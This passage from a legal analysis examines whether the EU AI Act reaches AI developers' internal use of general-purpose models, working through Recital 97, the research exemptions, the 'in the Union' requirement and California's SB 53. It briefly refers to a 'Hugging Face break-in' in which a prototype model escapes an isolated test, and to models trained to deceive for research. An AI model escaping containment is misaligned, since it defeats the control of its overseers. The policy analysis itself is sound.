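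Pistillo also considers a broader argument that does not require an AI system. The Act requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase that the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines to include use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a developer would place a model on the market by using it in its own business. Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

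The Act's purpose gives better support for covering internal use. If internal use counted for ordinary AI systems but not for those built on general-purpose models, the Act would cover a company's weaker in-house tools and miss its most capable ones. However, the Act sets different duties for systems and models, and the legislature may have chosen to regulate models only when they reach customers.

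### The exception for internal processes

Recital 97 also contains an exception for internal use. It applies only if the developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and the rights of natural persons are not affected. A model that summarizes minutes of staff meetings would normally qualify, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because it affects their rights.

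Under the next sentence of the recital, general-purpose models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP is far above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so a developer using one could not rely on this exception unless it rebutted that presumption. The developer could still reply that the "relevant" obligations apply only once a model is placed on the market, and that the sentence does not remove that requirement.

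The European Commission's 2025 guidelines turn the exception into a reason for coverage. Under them, a developer can place a model on the market by using it in-house, if that use is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this, and both documents call for a case-by-case assessment.

A rule that the Act does not apply when certain conditions are met doesn't imply that the Act applies whenever one of them is missing, because the developer may still not have placed the model on the market. The Commission can answer that nobody would write an exception for some internal processes if all of them were already outside the Act. This is a good answer, and it suggests that the drafters thought the Act covered some internal use, but it does not identify which uses.

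Much would depend on how "essential" is interpreted. If a developer keeps Harned's large "teacher" model in-house and sells the "student" in the EU, the Commission could argue that the teacher was essential because the product would not exist without it. The argument is weaker if the internal model only helps engineers work faster, because they could have built the same product without it, perhaps a year later. As models take over more of the engineering, that distinction will be harder to draw.

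### How far the research exemptions go

Article 2(8) exempts work on a model before anyone uses it for its purpose. Pistillo distinguishes this from using a finished model to do research on something else. Suppose engineers use an in-house model A to design model B. Their work on B is exempt development, but they have already put the system containing A into service, so the exemption no longer covers A.

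The exclusion in Article 3(63) is harder to overcome. It applies to models used for research "before they are placed on the market", wording that doesn't clearly fit a model the company never intends to release. Such a model could be seen as always in the period before release, or "before" could make sense only if a release is planned. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so it would not apply to a model that also does the company's everyday programming. But "sole" appears only in the recital, so this argument has the same weakness as the one about the developer's own system.

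The word "sole" appears in Article 2(6) itself. The Act does not define scientific research, though Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's rules on chemicals, which define scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Those rules treat efforts to improve a product or a production process separately. Applied to AI, the test would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but not a model built to improve the next commercial model.

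The comparison is useful for purpose but not for scale, because, as Pistillo points out, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and nobody doubts that it serves science. EU data protection law also takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. OpenAI could therefore argue that its prototype served only science. But according to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company trained the prototype to advance persistence and collaboration among agents, abilities that make commercial products more useful. The work looks product-oriented on Pistillo's test.

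Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this limit on the exemption probably would not have helped the Commission with the Hugging Face break-in. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory that aims to gather data and check that a system conforms to the Act. A test that the company meant to isolate doesn't fit that definition, even if the model breaks out into the real world.

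### What "in the Union" requires

Even if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, it has to happen in the Union. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret this. As an example of own use in the Union, his memorandum describes a developer that gives staff in its EU offices access to an internal system.

The location of the servers should not decide whether the rules apply. A company that serves European customers from Virginia places its model on the Union market, and it would be odd to treat its own staff in Europe differently. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it within the Union. An engineer in Dublin who works with a model running in Texas is using it in Dublin. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so one such engineer could be enough, although a court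 might hesitate to regulate an entire model because of one person's use.

If nobody in the EU uses the system, the Commission might turn to Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when the output "is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a developer running a research system abroad and sharing the results with its European staff. Taken literally, the provision would also cover an internal system that writes code for an app that Germans install on their phones.

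However, Article 2(1)(c) applies to AI systems and does not impose the duties for general-purpose models. Recital 97 cannot easily extend those duties to this case, because it applies only if the provider markets the system or puts it into service. The Act's exemption for defense describes systems that are "not placed on the market or put into service in the Union" although their output is used there. The drafters thus treated using a system's output in the Union as different from putting the system into service there. A foreign developer covered by Article 2(1)(c) would have only the duties for AI systems, and most of these concern sensitive uses such as hiring, so few would apply to an in-house programming tool.

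Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers located in the Union, has a similar limit. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's European staff might be deployers. That is doubtful, because a deployer is whoever uses a system "under its authority", which describes an employer better than an employee. An Irish subsidiary could be a deployer, but it would have only a deployer's duties.

### Case 4 with and without staff in the EU

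In Case 4, only the company's employees use the model. Suppose the company is based in California, runs the model in Texas and has 50 engineers in Dublin who use it every day through an in-house coding assistant.

The Act probably applies to this version of the case, but the question is close. The company has put the assistant into service for its own use in the Union, which counts as placing the model on the market under Recital 97. Because the engineers also write ordinary software, scientific research is not the assistant's sole purpose. If the Act applies, the company would have all the duties for models with systemic risk. A court that refused to let a recital widen Article 2(1)(a) would reach the opposite result.

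The company could also avoid the question cheaply by blocking the Dublin office from the model and letting those 50 engineers use an older one, or by moving them outside the EU, to London or Zurich. In the earlier worked example, a developer that withdrew from the EU market lost $1 billion a year in profit. Keeping a model from 50 employees would cost a small fraction of that, so a rule that depends on where staff use a model is much easier to avoid than one that depends on where customers are.

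If the company has no staff or customers in the EU, the duties for general-purpose models almost certainly do not apply, however capable the model is and whatever damage it does in Europe. The company supplies nothing in the EU, and no one there uses the system.

If the company sells other products in the EU, the Commission could cite its example of internal processes that are essential for a product or service. That argument might work for a model that a European service depends on every day. It is weak for a model that only helps with research on a successor, unless the company intends to sell the successor in the EU. The company would then have duties for the successor, and the Commission could learn something about the internal model through those duties. For example, companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, describe how they plan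 to develop a model over the next six months, including any help from other AI models.

### California's express rule

SB 53 avoids most of this argument because it explicitly covers internal use. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. A Californian company in Case 4 therefore cannot claim that being unavailable for sale puts its model outside the law, whether its engineers use a bare model or a coding assistant. It is uncertain which companies outside California SB 53 covers, but the internal-use duty applies to any large frontier developer it does cover. According to Huxiu's commentary, an Illinois act also lists development among the activities that trigger its rules.

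### What would settle the question

The Commission could act fastest, by issuing guidance, although guidance would not bind the courts. Interoperable Europe reports that companies and others affected by the Act have asked for more detail on its research exemptions. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* identifies these as Articles 2(6) and 2(8), and mentions pre-clinical research and product development as being of particular interest. Guidance written for drug companies may not help much with AI developers. To be useful here, the Commission's guidance would have to state whether an in-house assistant counts as a system in service, and whether remote access from an EU office counts as use in the Union.

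The Court of Justice could settle the question with a ruling, but it needs a suitable case. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and the company challenged the fine, the judges might decide the case on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in without ruling on the prototype's status. An incident that involved only an unreleased model used by staff in the EU would be a clearer test case.

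An amendment could remove the need to rely on a recital. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act in July, but Article 2(1)(a) still covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. If the legislature added "putting into service" for models and defined it to include a developer's own use, the Act would cover the company with engineers in Dublin. It would still not cover the company without European staff, because the use would have to be in the Union. To reach that company, the legislature could require any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to meet the duties for every model it uses internally. A developer that sold an older model in Paris would then have to report on the stronger one it kept in California, but a developer with no European business would remain outside the Act.
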